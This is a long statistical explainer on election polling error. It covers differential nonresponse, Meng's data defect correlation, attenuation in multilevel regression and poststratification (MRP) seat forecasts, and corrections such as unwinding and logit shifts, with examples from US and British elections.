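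Even a much smaller gap in response rates can matter. If 5% of Democrats and 4.6% of Republicans respond, an evenly split cell will look 52.1% Democratic in the sample. The pollster sees only the overall response rate of 4.8%.

Dividing the cells by past vote removes the bias only if Democrats and Republicans with the same past vote answer equally often.

### The log-odds of R

The statisticians behind the first MRP paper also wrote down a model of this problem. Little and Gelman (1997), in *Modeling Differential Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, define a relative response rate *R*. If *r*<sub>D</sub> and *r*<sub>R</sub> are the response rates of Democrats and Republicans, then

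$$R = \frac{r_D}{r_D + r_R}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the two parties respond equally. In the tied cell above, *R* is 5/9, or 0.556.

Let θ be the Democratic share among voters in a cell and ȳ the share among respondents. Democratic respondents are a fraction θ*r*<sub>D</sub> of the cell and Republican respondents a fraction (1 − θ)*r*<sub>R</sub>. Dividing one by the other gives the odds among respondents:

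$$\frac{\bar{y}}{1-\bar{y}} = \frac{\theta\, r_D}{(1-\theta)\, r_R} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \frac{R}{1-R}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{logit}(\bar{y}) = \text{logit}(\theta) + \text{logit}(R)$$

With *R* = 0.556, the last term is 0.22 in every cell. An MRP model is usually a logistic regression, which also adds up effects on the log-odds scale. The regression would therefore fit these respondents well by raising its intercept by 0.22. Its estimates of the differences between ages, races and states would be correct, and checking the fit would not reveal the bias.

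The survey determines only ȳ, so any value of θ is possible with a suitable *R*. Knowing the overall response rate doesn't narrow the range much. Little and Gelman give the example of a survey with a 70% response rate in which 20% of respondents say yes. The true figure could be anywhere from 14%, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, to 44%, if they would all have said yes. For a poll with a 7.4% response rate, like the AP-NORC survey, and an even split among respondents, the same calculation gives a range of 3.7% to 96.3%.

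The analyst has to assume something about *R* to get a useful answer. In the example, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely raises the estimate from 20% to 27.8%, so that assumption isn't neutral. Limiting *R* to between 0.4 and 0.6 gives 20.5%. Even that range is wide for an election, because a tie among respondents would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 40% and 60%.

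After an election, θ is known and *R* can be estimated. Little and Gelman did this for seven national telephone polls CBS ran in the last two weeks of the 1988 presidential campaign, comparing them with the results in 48 states. Before weighting, the average *R* across states for supporters of George H. W. Bush was 0.524, so Bush supporters were about 10% more likely to be in the sample than supporters of Michael Dukakis. CBS weighted its polls by sex, race, age and education, but with those weights the average was still about 0.515, equivalent to being 6% more likely. In a tied state, the weights would have reduced Bush's estimated share from 52.4% to 51.5%.

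*R* also varied between states, with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, and the weights did not reduce this variation. The error in a tied state could easily be 4 points above or below the average error. When the model allowed for both the average imbalance and this variation, the mean absolute error of the state estimates fell from 4.1 points to 3.1. This is a best case, because the distribution of *R* came from the same election results that the estimates were meant to predict.

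### Why a correlation of 0.005 can ruin a large sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, describes the same problem with a correlation instead of a ratio of response rates. Give each of the *N* people in the population a value *I*, which is 1 if they answer the survey and 0 if they don't, and a value *y*, which is 1 if they support a given candidate. If a fraction *f* of the population answers, the error of the sample average is the covariance of *I* and *y* divided by *f*. The standard deviation of *I* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so the error can be written as

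$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{y}_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of *y*, which is close to 0.5 in a close race, and ρ is the correlation between answering the survey and supporting the candidate. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. The formula is exact however the pollster collected the sample, as long as people answer truthfully.

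Meng imagines combining the 2016 election polls into one sample of 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005 for Trump supporters, the error in his share is

$$-0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5 = -0.025$$

or 2.5 points too low. The conventional margin of error for a sample of this size is 0.06 points. A simple random sample of about 400 people would have the same average squared error, so the other 2.3 million interviews are effectively wasted.

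A correlation of 0.005 is larger than it sounds, because the correlation has to be small when hardly anyone responds. In a tied race, it means that 0.95% of Trump supporters and 1.05% of everyone else responded, a ratio of about 0.9. Random sampling would typically keep the correlation to around 1/√*N*, which is 0.00007 for the eligible voters of the United States, about 75 times smaller.

The formula seems to offer a way out, since a larger *f* reduces the error if ρ stays the same. But ρ won't stay the same if the pollster simply contacts more people and the two parties keep responding at the same relative rates:

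| Interviews | Correlation (absolute value) | Error | Conventional margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 2.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 2,300,000 | 0.005 | 2.5 points | 0.06 points |

The correlation grows with the sample size and exactly offsets the benefit of the extra interviews. Applying a correlation from one survey to another of a very different size is therefore risky. A correlation of 0.005 in a poll of 1,000 Americans would imply an error of 120 points, which is impossible. *R* is easier to apply to other surveys because it doesn't depend on how many people the pollster contacts.

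Meng also gives a version of the formula for a population divided into groups, which applies directly to plain poststratification:

$$\text{error} = \sum_c \pi_c\, \rho_c \sqrt{\frac{1-f_c}{f_c}}\; \sigma_c$$

A perfect frame makes every cell share π<sub>c</sub> correct. The correlation within each cell, ρ<sub>c</sub>, remains, and the frame has no information about it.

Meng estimated the correlation using the 2016 Cooperative Election Study. Among respondents confirmed as voters by official records, it averaged about −0.0045 across states for Trump and was close to zero for Clinton. The errors for Trump were largest relative to the conventional margin of error in the states with the most voters. A bias of a few points is hard to notice in a state with 100 respondents, where the standard error is 5 points, but it is several standard errors in a state with 4,000.

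### The 2024 Cooperative Election Study

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated this analysis for the 2024 edition, a survey of 60,000 American adults. It is a good test of whether matching the census is enough, because YouGov draws a random set of adults from the American Community Survey and matches each one to the most similar person in its own panel. The published weights use the 2024 result and would hide the error a forecaster would have faced, so Chooi left them out and compared the matched sample directly with each state's result.

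| | Trump | Harris |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average correlation, all respondents | −0.0044 | about 0 |
| Average correlation, validated voters | −0.0030 | 0.0013 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error, all respondents | 13 points | 5 points |
| Typical error, validated voters | 12 points | 7 points |

The matched sample understated Trump's share in every state. In California and Texas, his result was more than ten standard errors from the estimate. In Vermont and Wyoming, which had fewer than 90 respondents each, his result was within the usual interval around the estimate.

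The typical error is almost the same among validated voters, people whom official records show to have voted, as among all respondents. Trump's correlation is a third smaller among validated voters, but there are fewer of them, and a smaller sample with the same error has a smaller correlation. The difference therefore doesn't show that they were much more representative. In 2016, about 55% of respondents were validated voters. If the proportion was similar in 2024, the smaller sample alone would take the correlation from −0.0044 to about −0.0033.

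Chooi also calculated an effective sample size for each state, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. It was between 12 and 22 everywhere except West Virginia, where it was 27. Pennsylvania's 2,503 interviews had an effective sample size of 18, and Wyoming's 88 had one of 17. These figures fit a single correlation of 0.0044 applied to every state, so they vary only with the fraction of voters interviewed. West Virginia has the highest because the survey interviewed the largest fraction of voters there, so its estimate was not necessarily better.

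Chooi estimates that a Pennsylvania survey would need about 130,000 respondents for an effective sample of 1,000, assuming the correlation stayed the same as the survey grew. If the relative response rates stayed the same instead, a sample of 130,000 would have the same bias as a sample of 2,503.

Much of the 12 or 13 points is probably not partisan bias. About 13% of respondents chose another candidate, weren't sure or didn't plan to vote, and the analysis of all respondents includes them in the denominator. Suppose a state is tied and respondents who name Trump or Harris are evenly split. If 13% name neither, each candidate has 43.5%, so the survey appears to understate both by 6.5 points even though it favours neither.

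The average correlations imply that in a tied state about 38% of respondents would choose Trump, 50% Harris and 12% neither. Harris's two-party share would be 57%, about 7 points too high, which is still a very large bias. Nonvoters can't account for it, because the survey also understated Trump and overstated Harris among validated voters.

The study did not test MRP, and its sample is cruder than those in most published polls. Matching brings each respondent close to a census record but leaves some differences, which pollsters normally remove by weighting. The census records describe all adults, not voters. A full MRP model could do better, especially if its cells include past vote. Still, the study shows how much bias a sample can have when it resembles the population only in its demographics.

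Chooi then tried a correction that a forecaster could have made before the election. It uses Meng's formula to predict the error in each state from the average correlation in the 2016 survey, the state's expected turnout and the variation in the 2024 answers, then subtracts that error. The typical error in Trump's share fell from 13 points to 5, compared with 9 points using the survey's own post-election weights.

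The improvement is impressive, but some of it comes from the denominator, because the 2016 survey also included people who named neither major candidate and the old correlation corrects for them as well. A forecaster could make much of that correction by using two-party shares. The two surveys were also similar in size and method, and Trump was a candidate both times. A single pair of elections can't show whether the correlation is stable. Chooi expects the correction to be less useful if the correlation shifts or the survey changes its sampling. In a year when the sample was already balanced, a correction this large would create a Republican bias of several points.

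### Nonresponse and the other explanations

Estimates of *R* and ρ come from comparing a poll with an election result, so they reflect anything that made the two differ. Little and Gelman had to assume that each state's result equalled the level of support among its registered voters. If Dukakis supporters had been less likely to vote, or had changed their minds in the last week, the estimate of *R* would have included that difference.

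The four main explanations for recent American polling errors are that Trump supporters were less likely to answer, that some respondents misreported their intentions, that some decided late, and that pollsters misjudged who would vote. A better turnout model can fix the frame, and better variables can reduce nonresponse bias, but neither will help if respondents' answers don't match their eventual votes.

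*Pre-election polls in 2020 had the largest errors in 40 years* (2021) reports a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), which found that polls in the last two weeks of the 2020 campaign overstated Joe Biden's support by 3.9 points. Campbell, who has written a history of polling failures, notes that the review also found polls underestimating Trump regardless of their method or how close to the election they were taken. This is evidence against late decisions as the main cause, since polls taken nearer the election should then have been noticeably more accurate. The underestimate across methods also counts against misreporting, at least if people are more embarrassed to name an unpopular candidate to an interviewer than on a website.

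Gelman doubts both explanations for other reasons. A large last-minute swing seems unlikely because voters in 2020 were highly polarised and there was no dramatic late news. He also sees little reason for a Trump supporter to take a poll and then claim to support Biden, since that would only make Trump look less popular. The pattern of state errors in 2016 didn't fit the theory of "shy" Trump voters either.

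For 2024, Chooi tested an extreme version of the late-decider explanation by counting every unsure respondent, about 6% of those asked, as a Trump voter. The survey still understated his support in every state. People who named Harris could still have voted for Trump later. Interviewing the same people again after the election is a better test, because who answered the first poll can't explain a change in their answers. YouGov's re-interviews in Britain found a late move away from Labour that year, so late decisions can matter in some elections.

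The strongest evidence on nonresponse comes from AAPOR's review of the 2024 polls. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) obtained individual respondents' answers from dozens of poll samples and weighted each sample in the same ways. The table shows the errors in Harris's lead; the error in her share is about half as large.

| Weighting | Average error in Harris's lead |
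|---|---:|
| None | +8.6 points |
| Demographics | +5.5 points |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | +3.4 points |

Matching the samples on demographics removed just over a third of the bias. If nonresponse caused all of the remaining 5.5 points, Trump supporters must have answered at about 0.9 times the rate of Harris supporters with the same demographics. Adding the 2020 vote reduced the bias further, though by slightly less than the table suggests, because 11 samples had not recorded that vote. Among the samples that had, demographic weighting alone left an error of 5.1 points. The experiment used weighting rather than MRP, but the samples would have had too few Trump supporters under either method.

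Pasek and colleagues also compared respondents with the election results in their counties. In the most Republican counties, the polls consistently overstated Democratic support. Republicans there were harder to reach than their Democratic neighbours, which the review describes as the most consequential gap found in the samples. A poll can therefore include the right number of people from every kind of county and still have the wrong mix of Democratic and Republican voters.

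Turnout also contributed to the bias. Most polls assumed that the 2024 electorate would be distributed much like the one in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden. The polls therefore had too many voters from Democratic counties, and Pasek and colleagues attribute a moderate share of the remaining bias to this excess. The polls also had too few people who had skipped the 2020 election but voted in 2024, a group that leaned Republican.

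The county comparison doesn't completely separate nonresponse from turnout. A poll may have too many Democrats from a Republican county because Republicans there refused to answer, or because the pollster wrongly classified some of those who did answer as unlikely to vote. Nonresponse is probably the larger part, since the bias was much larger before any weighting, and weighting by past vote removed more of it than weighting by demographics alone. The reviews provide much weaker evidence of how large that part is.

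They also do not settle whether the reluctance is specific to Trump's supporters. The Conversation's *Election polls in 2020 produced error of unusual magnitude* quotes Daniel Merkle, then AAPOR's president, who thought the problem might fade once Trump was off the ballot, or might reflect a wider loss of trust among conservatives. The midterm results seem to support the first possibility. According to figures from Pasek and colleagues, polls overstated the Democratic lead by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024, but by only 0.1 in 2018, and they understated it by 0.6 in 2022. However, midterm voters tend to be more interested in politics, and the Republicans among them may be more willing to answer polls than Republicans who vote only for president.

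The November 2026 midterms took place after AAPOR's review. In a first look at the polls, Keeter found that Democratic supporters were more likely to take surveys, yet the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Knowing which party's supporters are more likely to respond is therefore not enough to predict the direction of a poll's error.

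## Why does MRP pull party strongholds toward the average?

Attenuation moves the areas' estimates toward each other, whereas differential nonresponse shifts them all toward the same party. A forecast with attenuation can therefore get the national vote right and still give dozens of seats to the wrong party.

### Pooling toward a prediction

In the earlier example of partial pooling, the model predicted a Democratic share of 48%, and the average of 25 respondents had a weight of 20%. Suppose the state's true share is 60%. Over many samples of 25, the respondents would average 60%, so the estimate would average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 48 = 50.4%, only a fifth of the way from the prediction to the true share. With 400 respondents, the weight rises to 80% and the estimate averages 57.6%.

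MRP pulls a stronghold's estimate toward the model's prediction for it, which causes no bias if the prediction is right. If the model predicts that a state will vote 70% Democratic and it does, the estimate will average 70% however few people the survey reached there. The bias therefore depends on how the model makes its prediction. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2018) explain in *Comparing Strategies for Estimating Constituency Opinion from National Survey Samples* that a multilevel model pulls each constituency's estimate toward the average of the whole sample unless it includes constituency-level predictors, in which case it pulls the estimate toward constituencies with similar characteristics. When they compared estimates with the 2010 British results, pooling toward the overall average contributed little by itself, and most of the improvement over raw constituency averages came from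 the predictors.

*On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) shows that, in the simplest model, pooling moves the estimate for a cell with hardly any respondents to the *unweighted* sample mean. The estimate then misses how the cell differs from the rest of the sample, and it also picks up the sample's partisan skew.

Let *R*² be the fraction of the true variation between states that the prediction explains, and *w* the weight on a state's own respondents. On average, the fraction of a state's departure from the national average that survives in the estimate is

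$$R^2 + w\,(1 - R^2)$$

The table applies this to states whose true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Variation between states that the prediction explains | Surviving departure, 25 respondents | Surviving departure, 400 respondents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 96% | 96% | 98% |

If a state 20 points above the average has only 25 respondents, MRP places it 10 points above the average with poor predictors and 19 points above with good ones. The quality of the predictors hardly matters when the state has 400 respondents.

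The predictors will never capture everything that makes a place unusual. More in Common gives the examples of a popular incumbent and a controversial council policy. For its final 2024 model, it interviewed extra people in constituencies with unusual contests, which raises *w* there, but it notes that nobody can do this in every constituency.

### Old results on new boundaries

In 2024, British forecasters lacked actual 2019 results to use as a predictor in most constituencies, because the boundary review had left only about 80 unchanged, according to YouGov's *Is this your prediction for the election?*. For the rest, the models used academic estimates of how each party would have done in 2019 on the new boundaries. YouGov called these estimates an important source of potential error.

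Random errors in a predictor shrink its coefficient. If a party's past vote shares vary between seats with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the estimates of those shares have errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the estimated coefficient will be only 144/(144 + 16) = 90% of its true size. The problem is worse for a new party such as Reform UK. Its nearest equivalent to a past result was the Brexit Party's result in 2019, and the Brexit Party had no candidate in many seats.

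Part of the flatness can come from the voters. In *Why is the MRP so variable* (2024), Chris Hanretty, a political scientist who worked on the polling company Survation's MRP model, ran the same simple regression on successive waves of the British Election Study. It predicted how people in each English constituency said they would vote from the parties' previous shares there. Under a uniform swing, an extra percentage point of Liberal Democrat support at the last election should go with an extra point now. In February 2014, more than a year before an election, it went with only a third of a point. The figure rose sharply around elections, and in the wave from the 2017 campaign the top of its confidence interval was just below a full point. It was quite low just before the 2015 election, but the Liberal Democrats did lose much of their local strength that year.

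Hanretty argues that people learn during campaigns which parties can win locally, and some then vote tactically. An MRP estimate made a year ahead may therefore describe current survey answers correctly but understate how much party support will differ between seats at the election. Changing the model's structure would not fix this, because the survey answers don't yet reflect that tactical voting.

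### Similar voters in different places

Most election models rely heavily on how respondents voted last time. In *Breaking the swingometer*, Fisher and Dibden (2024) point out that such a model is built around a table of where each party's former voters have gone. If the table is the same everywhere, a declining party loses the same *proportion* of its vote in every seat.

Suppose a party falls from 45% to 25% nationally, wins no new voters and keeps the same fraction of its old ones everywhere. That fraction is 25/45, or 56%, so the party drops from 60% to 33% in a stronghold and from 30% to 17% in a weak seat. If it instead lost 20 points in both places, it would have 40% and 10%. To produce those figures, the model would need to estimate that the party kept 67% of its old voters in the stronghold and only 33% in the weak seat.

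Lauderdale (2023) warns in *MRP*, a set of slides for a British Polling Council event, that otherwise similar people in different constituencies generally don't behave the same way. Including the constituency's past result as a predictor helps, but a model without interactions moves the scores of the party's former voters and of everyone else by the same amount.

A simple model usually does well in the average state and badly at the extremes. *PoSSUM* (2025), which sets out a protocol for surveying social-media users with AI language models, recommends adding an interaction between a person's past vote and the area's past vote. This lets voters' loyalty to a party vary with the party's local strength. The interaction adds only a few coefficients, whereas estimating a separate loyalty rate for every state would need far more data.

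Errors in individual records can flatten a forecast too. Imagine that 90% of past Democratic voters and 10% of past Republican voters support the Democrat now, and that the survey has equal numbers of each but puts a random 10% of each group in the wrong one. Among people recorded as past Democratic voters, support is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82%. Among recorded Republicans it is 18%. If the frame has the correct past-vote totals, the errors look like this:

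| District's past Democratic share | True support now | Estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 34% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 66% | 62.8% |

The estimates have no partisan bias on average, but each district's estimate is a fifth of the way from its true vote share to 50%. Careless matching to a voter file could cause errors like these. False recall has the opposite effect when respondents misremember their past vote as matching their current one. Past vote then looks like a stronger predictor than it is, and the estimates for different districts end up too far apart.

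### Two regression slopes

A good forecast should flatten some of the differences between seats. For example, a forecaster might have enough information to tell two strong seats from two weak ones, but not to tell the seats within each pair apart.

| Seat | Result | Calibrated forecast | Flattened forecast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 55 |
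| **Slope when estimates are regressed on results** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| **Slope when results are regressed on estimates** | | **1.0** | **2.0** |

In the calibrated forecast, the party's results average 40 in the seats where its estimate was 40 and 60 in the seats where its estimate was 60, and the forecaster could not have done better. Yet the party did worse than forecast in its weakest seat and better than forecast in its strongest, which looks just like attenuation. A regression of the estimates on the results has a slope of 0.8.

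Any imperfect forecast pulls strongholds toward the average. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, show that when predictions from ordinary linear regression are regressed on the outcomes, the slope equals *R*², the share of variation the predictions explain. The slope is below one even though the predictions are unbiased for any given set of predictor values, because selecting the seats with the highest results also selects for seats where the unpredictable part of the vote happened to be high.

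Regressing the results on the estimates, rather than the estimates on the results, reveals a fault. In the flattened forecast the slope is 2, meaning each extra point in the estimate goes with two extra points in the result, so a forecaster who knew this could have improved every estimate by doubling its distance from 50. For the districts with misrecorded past votes, the slope is 1.25. A slope below 1 would mean that the estimates were too far apart.

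Small samples and noisy area-level predictors lower the slope from regressing the estimates on the actual results. They leave the slope from regressing the actual results on the estimates at one, as long as the model gives its information the right weight. Missing interactions and misrecorded individuals can push this second slope above one, but in practice people often look only at the first. For their uncorrected 2024 estimates in US districts, Metrick and Wang regressed the error on the actual Republican share and got a slope of −0.35, equivalent to a slope of 0.65 for the estimates themselves. That figure combines ordinary shrinkage with the effect of any faults in the model or data.

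Correcting the first slope as if it were a fault makes a forecast worse. Stretching the calibrated forecast by 1/0.8 would raise that slope to one and move the estimates to 37.5 and 62.5, but the typical (root-mean-square) error would rise from 5.0 points to 5.6.

Stretching the estimates a little can still be reasonable, because a list of calibrated point estimates contains too few extreme seats. The calibrated forecast has no seat above 60%, although one seat voted 65%. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a remedy that the statistician Thomas Louis derived in 1984, which spreads a set of estimates until their variance matches that of the true values. In the example, this means stretching the estimates by a factor of 1.12, to 38.8 and 61.2, which raises the typical error to 5.1. The method matches only the mean and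 variance, so it can work badly when the distribution is skewed, as it is for a party with a few strongholds and little support elsewhere.

If the model is calibrated, seat counts based on posterior draws don't need this stretch. Each draw scatters the seats around their point estimates, so the draws have about as much spread as real results. If the second slope is above one, the draws are probably wrong too.

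Forecasters know before the election which seats were strongholds last time, but not which will be strongholds this time. A calibrated model should therefore have no average error in the seats that were strongholds last time, whatever the first slope is.

### How flattening changes the seat count

Under first-past-the-post, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, so the number of seats a party wins depends on how its vote is distributed as well as on its total. A party loses the same number of points everywhere under a uniform swing, and the same fraction of its previous vote under a proportional swing. The table applies both swings to a party that falls from 45% to 25% overall, in five invented seats where 34% is enough to win.

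| Seat | Last result | After uniform swing | After proportional swing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60 | 40 | 33.3 |
| B | 55 | 35 | 30.6 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 27.8 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 22.2 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 11.1 |
| **Average** | **45** | **25** | **25.0** |
| **Seats won now** | | **2** | **0** |

If the true swing is uniform but the model produces a proportional one, the forecast gets the party's average share right but shows it losing both seats it should have held. The error understates the seat count of a party whose remaining seats are its strongholds. It overstates the seat count of a party far ahead, because it raises that party's estimated share in its weak seats enough to win them. In a British landslide, pulling estimates toward the average therefore tends to exaggerate the winner's majority.

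The pull toward the average also hurts small parties with concentrated support. The Week in Polls' *MRP vs MRP* (2024) compares, seat by seat, the MRP estimates that YouGov and Survation published in April 2024 from nearly the same dates. YouGov had the Liberal Democrats on 12% with 49 seats, and Survation had them on 10% with 22. The two-point difference in votes explains only part of the gap in seats. Survation showed the party losing 17 or 18 points in Bath, Twickenham and St Albans, all seats it already held, even though its national share had barely changed. In the 37 seats where the Conservatives had polled below 15% in 2019, Survation had their vote rising by 0.1 points on average while it collapsed nationally. YouGov, which had just started adjusting for attenuation, had it falling by 1.8 points in those seats.

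A proportional swing isn't necessarily a mistake, though. In 2024 a uniform one was arithmetically impossible. The polls had the Conservatives down 24 points, and Fisher and Dibden counted 102 constituencies where they had not won 24% in the first place. Smaller losses in those seats meant larger ones elsewhere. The question was how much larger, and history gave forecasters no firm answer:

| Heavy defeat | How the losses fell |
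|---|---|
| Labour, 1983 | Fairly uniform |
| Conservatives, 1997 | Mostly uniform, smaller in the weakest seats |
| Conservatives, 1945 | Somewhat proportional |
| Labour in Scotland, 2015 | Broadly proportional |
| Conservatives, 1906 | Worse than proportional in the strongest seats |
| Progressive Conservatives in Canada, 1993 | Worse than proportional in the strongest seats |

The Liberal Democrats in 2015 fit neither pattern. They lost about two thirds of their vote, but sitting MPs who stood again did 10.8 points better on average than the party's losses elsewhere implied. As a result, the party kept as many seats as a uniform swing would have given it, whereas a proportional swing would have left it with none.

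Focaldata's *Bi_Focal #17* (2024) looked at British elections since 1974 and found that swings usually became more proportional as a party lost more of its vote. It then changed the slope of the Conservative losses in each published MRP while holding the party's national share fixed. YouGov's forecast of 140 Conservative seats fell to 96 with a proportional swing and to 130 with the slope from that year's local elections. When Focaldata applied the local-election slope to every model, Electoral Calculus still had 84 Conservative seats and More in Common had 213, because their national shares differed. An error in the national share could therefore change a seat forecast more than an error in the slope.

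### Survation's 2024 forecast

Survation's model did not correct for attenuation. Just before the vote, Hanretty explained that the team had kept the 2019 version because its models had predicted seats reasonably well in 2017 and 2019. He said the forecast could fail if the national vote shares were wrong, or if the model put the right number of votes in the wrong places. He thought the first was the greater risk but saw little sign of it.

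The final forecast was 470 Labour seats and 68 Conservative. In the post-mortem he wrote the day after the election, Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, compared it with the results then available:

| Party | Forecast seats | 95% interval | Actual seats | Forecast vote | Actual vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Labour | 470 | 439–500 | 411 | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| Conservative | 68 | 40–100 | 121 | 22.5% | 24.4% |
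| Liberal Democrat | 59 | 48–70 | 71 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Reform UK | 15 | 5–27 | 4 | 14.5% | 14.7% |

The model overestimated Labour's lead over the Conservatives by almost 8 points. It also gave Labour almost no chance of winning fewer than the 418 seats it took in 1997, and Survation repeated this in public. The model predicted the right winner in 83.8% of seats.

For comparison, Hanretty applied uniform swings within England, Scotland and Wales, using the model's own national shares. The typical error in a party's constituency share was 7.6 points with uniform swing and 5.6 with MRP. For the Conservatives, it was 8.2 with uniform swing and 4.4 with MRP. Uniform swing did slightly better for the Greens and the Scottish National Party, and clearly better for Plaid Cymru.

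The seat totals were much closer. Uniform swing gave the Conservatives 195 seats, 74 too many, and Labour 379, 32 too few but closer to the result than Survation's 470. It left the Conservatives too many of their strongholds, but its Labour vote was 6 points too high, which offset part of that error by giving some of those seats to Labour.

Hanretty reran the model with the correct national shares to test whether the error came from those shares or from how the model distributed votes across constituencies. He weighted each respondent by their party's actual share divided by its forecast share, so a Labour supporter had a weight of 34.7/40.7 = 0.85. The rerun averaged 406 Labour seats and 113 Conservative seats, and only Reform's result was outside its interval. He then plotted results against forecasts, which is the right direction for this test, and saw no attenuation for the three parties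 with the most seats, though it remained for the Greens and Reform. He concluded that the survey's national shares had been wrong and that the model had distributed the votes about correctly.

The rerun is good evidence about the seat totals but weaker evidence about individual seats, where the typical error fell only from 5.6 points to 5.1. Many of the largest errors were in places such as Blackburn and Leicester South, where a strong independent stood, and changing the national shares could not have corrected them.

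The rerun also suggests why an error in a party's national share can look like attenuation. In a logistic model, correcting that error changes the party's estimated share most in seats where it is closest to 50%. Adding 0.1 to the party's log-odds in every seat raises it from 20% to 21.6% in a weak seat but from 40% to 42.4% in a strong one. A model that understates the Conservatives' log-odds by the same amount everywhere will therefore understate their share by more points in the seats they might hold.

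### Unwinding

YouGov introduced an adjustment for attenuation in April 2024 and called it "unwinding". English (2024), in *YouGov MRP*, explains that regression pulls estimates toward the mean, so constituency shares "bunch up". The algorithm uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's vote usually varies between constituencies. It then adjusts the constituency shares in the model's posterior draws to bring their spread closer to that pattern. Unwinding resembles Louis's method, except that it takes the target spread from past elections rather than the current data.

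The unwinding adjustment makes the swing less proportional, but not uniform. After applying it, YouGov still projected that the Conservatives would lose 24 points in South Devon and 3 in Liverpool Riverside, where they had few votes to lose.

YouGov's final projection was 431 seats for Labour and 102 for the Conservatives. With two seats still to declare, the actual totals were 412 and 121. YouGov (2024) reported that it had called 92% of seats correctly, and said unwinding had helped it call Conservative holds such as Huntingdon, Broxbourne, and Hereford and South Herefordshire. That report didn't include the projection without unwinding, so readers can't tell from it how many seat projections the adjustment changed or whether it made some of them less accurate.

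Focaldata did publish both versions, the day before the vote:

| | Labour | Conservative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Focaldata without unwinding | 476 | 68 |
| Focaldata with unwinding | 444 | 108 |
| Result | 411 | 121 |

The adjustment moved 40 seats to the Conservatives without changing any party's national share. Focaldata (2024) listed it first among the ways the forecast could be wrong. The company thought a more than proportional swing was unlikely, but admitted that it didn't know where the true slope would fall between uniform and proportional. It also acknowledged that the local election results had strongly suggested a proportional swing.

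Hanretty objects that unwinding can get the seats right for the wrong reason. If a sample has too few Conservatives, the forecast gives them too few seats. Stretching the distribution restores some of those seats, so the two errors partly cancel and hide the problem in the sample. The published shares fit this account. Focaldata had Labour on 40.0% and YouGov had it on 39%, both well above the result, and both companies still gave Labour too many seats after unwinding. YouGov (2024) found faults in its sample in a review later that year, but also a real late swing away from Labour that continued after it published its final estimates.

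The comparison with Survation strengthens the objection. Survation's model and Focaldata's unadjusted model both put the Conservatives on 68 seats. Correcting the national shares raised Survation's figure to 113, and unwinding raised Focaldata's to 108. If correcting the shares would have raised Focaldata's figure by as much as Survation's, applying both corrections would have given the Conservatives around 150 seats, about 30 too many.

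Hanretty's other argument is weaker. Even with the true national shares, his model's typical error was 5.1 points and uniform swing's was 7.1, so he couldn't see how moving toward uniform swing would help. But a blend of two forecasts can beat the better one if their errors aren't too strongly correlated. With these figures, giving uniform swing a small weight would have reduced the error if the correlation was below about 0.72, but Hanretty doesn't report it. His rerun supports his view better, because it showed no visible attenuation for the largest parties.

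Pollsters defend the adjustment by arguing that the tendency to flatten is known before the election, when nobody can yet reweight a survey to the true result. In 2024, the adjustment cut Focaldata's seat error from 53 to 13 for the Conservatives and from 65 to 33 for Labour. It would have made the forecast worse in a year when the sample was right and the swing was proportional.

Focaldata has since moved away from the historical version. In its 2025 review, it called methods built mostly on past elections "in some ways arbitrary", because nothing guarantees that the old patterns will hold. Its replacement, which it calls "regradienting", estimates the spread of each party's vote from the survey. Applied to the 2024 data afterwards, it came closer to the actual spread for five of the seven main parties and matched the Conservatives' almost exactly. A matching spread is encouraging for the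 seat count, but it doesn't show that the model is well calibrated, because a well-calibrated model's point estimates should vary less than the results.

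## Can the last election be used to correct the next forecast?

After an election, analysts can see how far a survey was from the result in every state or district. Some adjust the model to match those results, usually to study how different groups voted. Others subtract the survey's error from their forecast of the next election, which works only if the survey's error is similar next time.

### Matching a result that is already known

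The usual way to match a model to a known result is the *logit shift*, the method behind Ghitza and Gelman's turnout correction. It adds the same number to the log-odds of every cell in an area so that the model's total for the area matches the result.

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of a district's Black voters and 40% of its other voters supported the Democrat. Black voters are 30% of the electorate, so the model's total is 55%, but the Democrat actually received 50%. The software converts the two predictions to log-odds (2.20 and −0.41), adds a trial shift to both, converts them back and recalculates the total:

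| Shift | Black voters | Other voters | District |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| −0.20 | 88.1% | 35.3% | 51.1% |
| −0.30 | 87.0% | 33.1% | 49.2% |
| **−0.26** | **87.4%** | **34.0%** | **50.0%** |

A lower shift always gives a lower total, so the software can find the right value quickly. The final shift lowers the estimate by 6 points for other voters but by less than 3 for Black voters, whose estimate is much closer to 100%.

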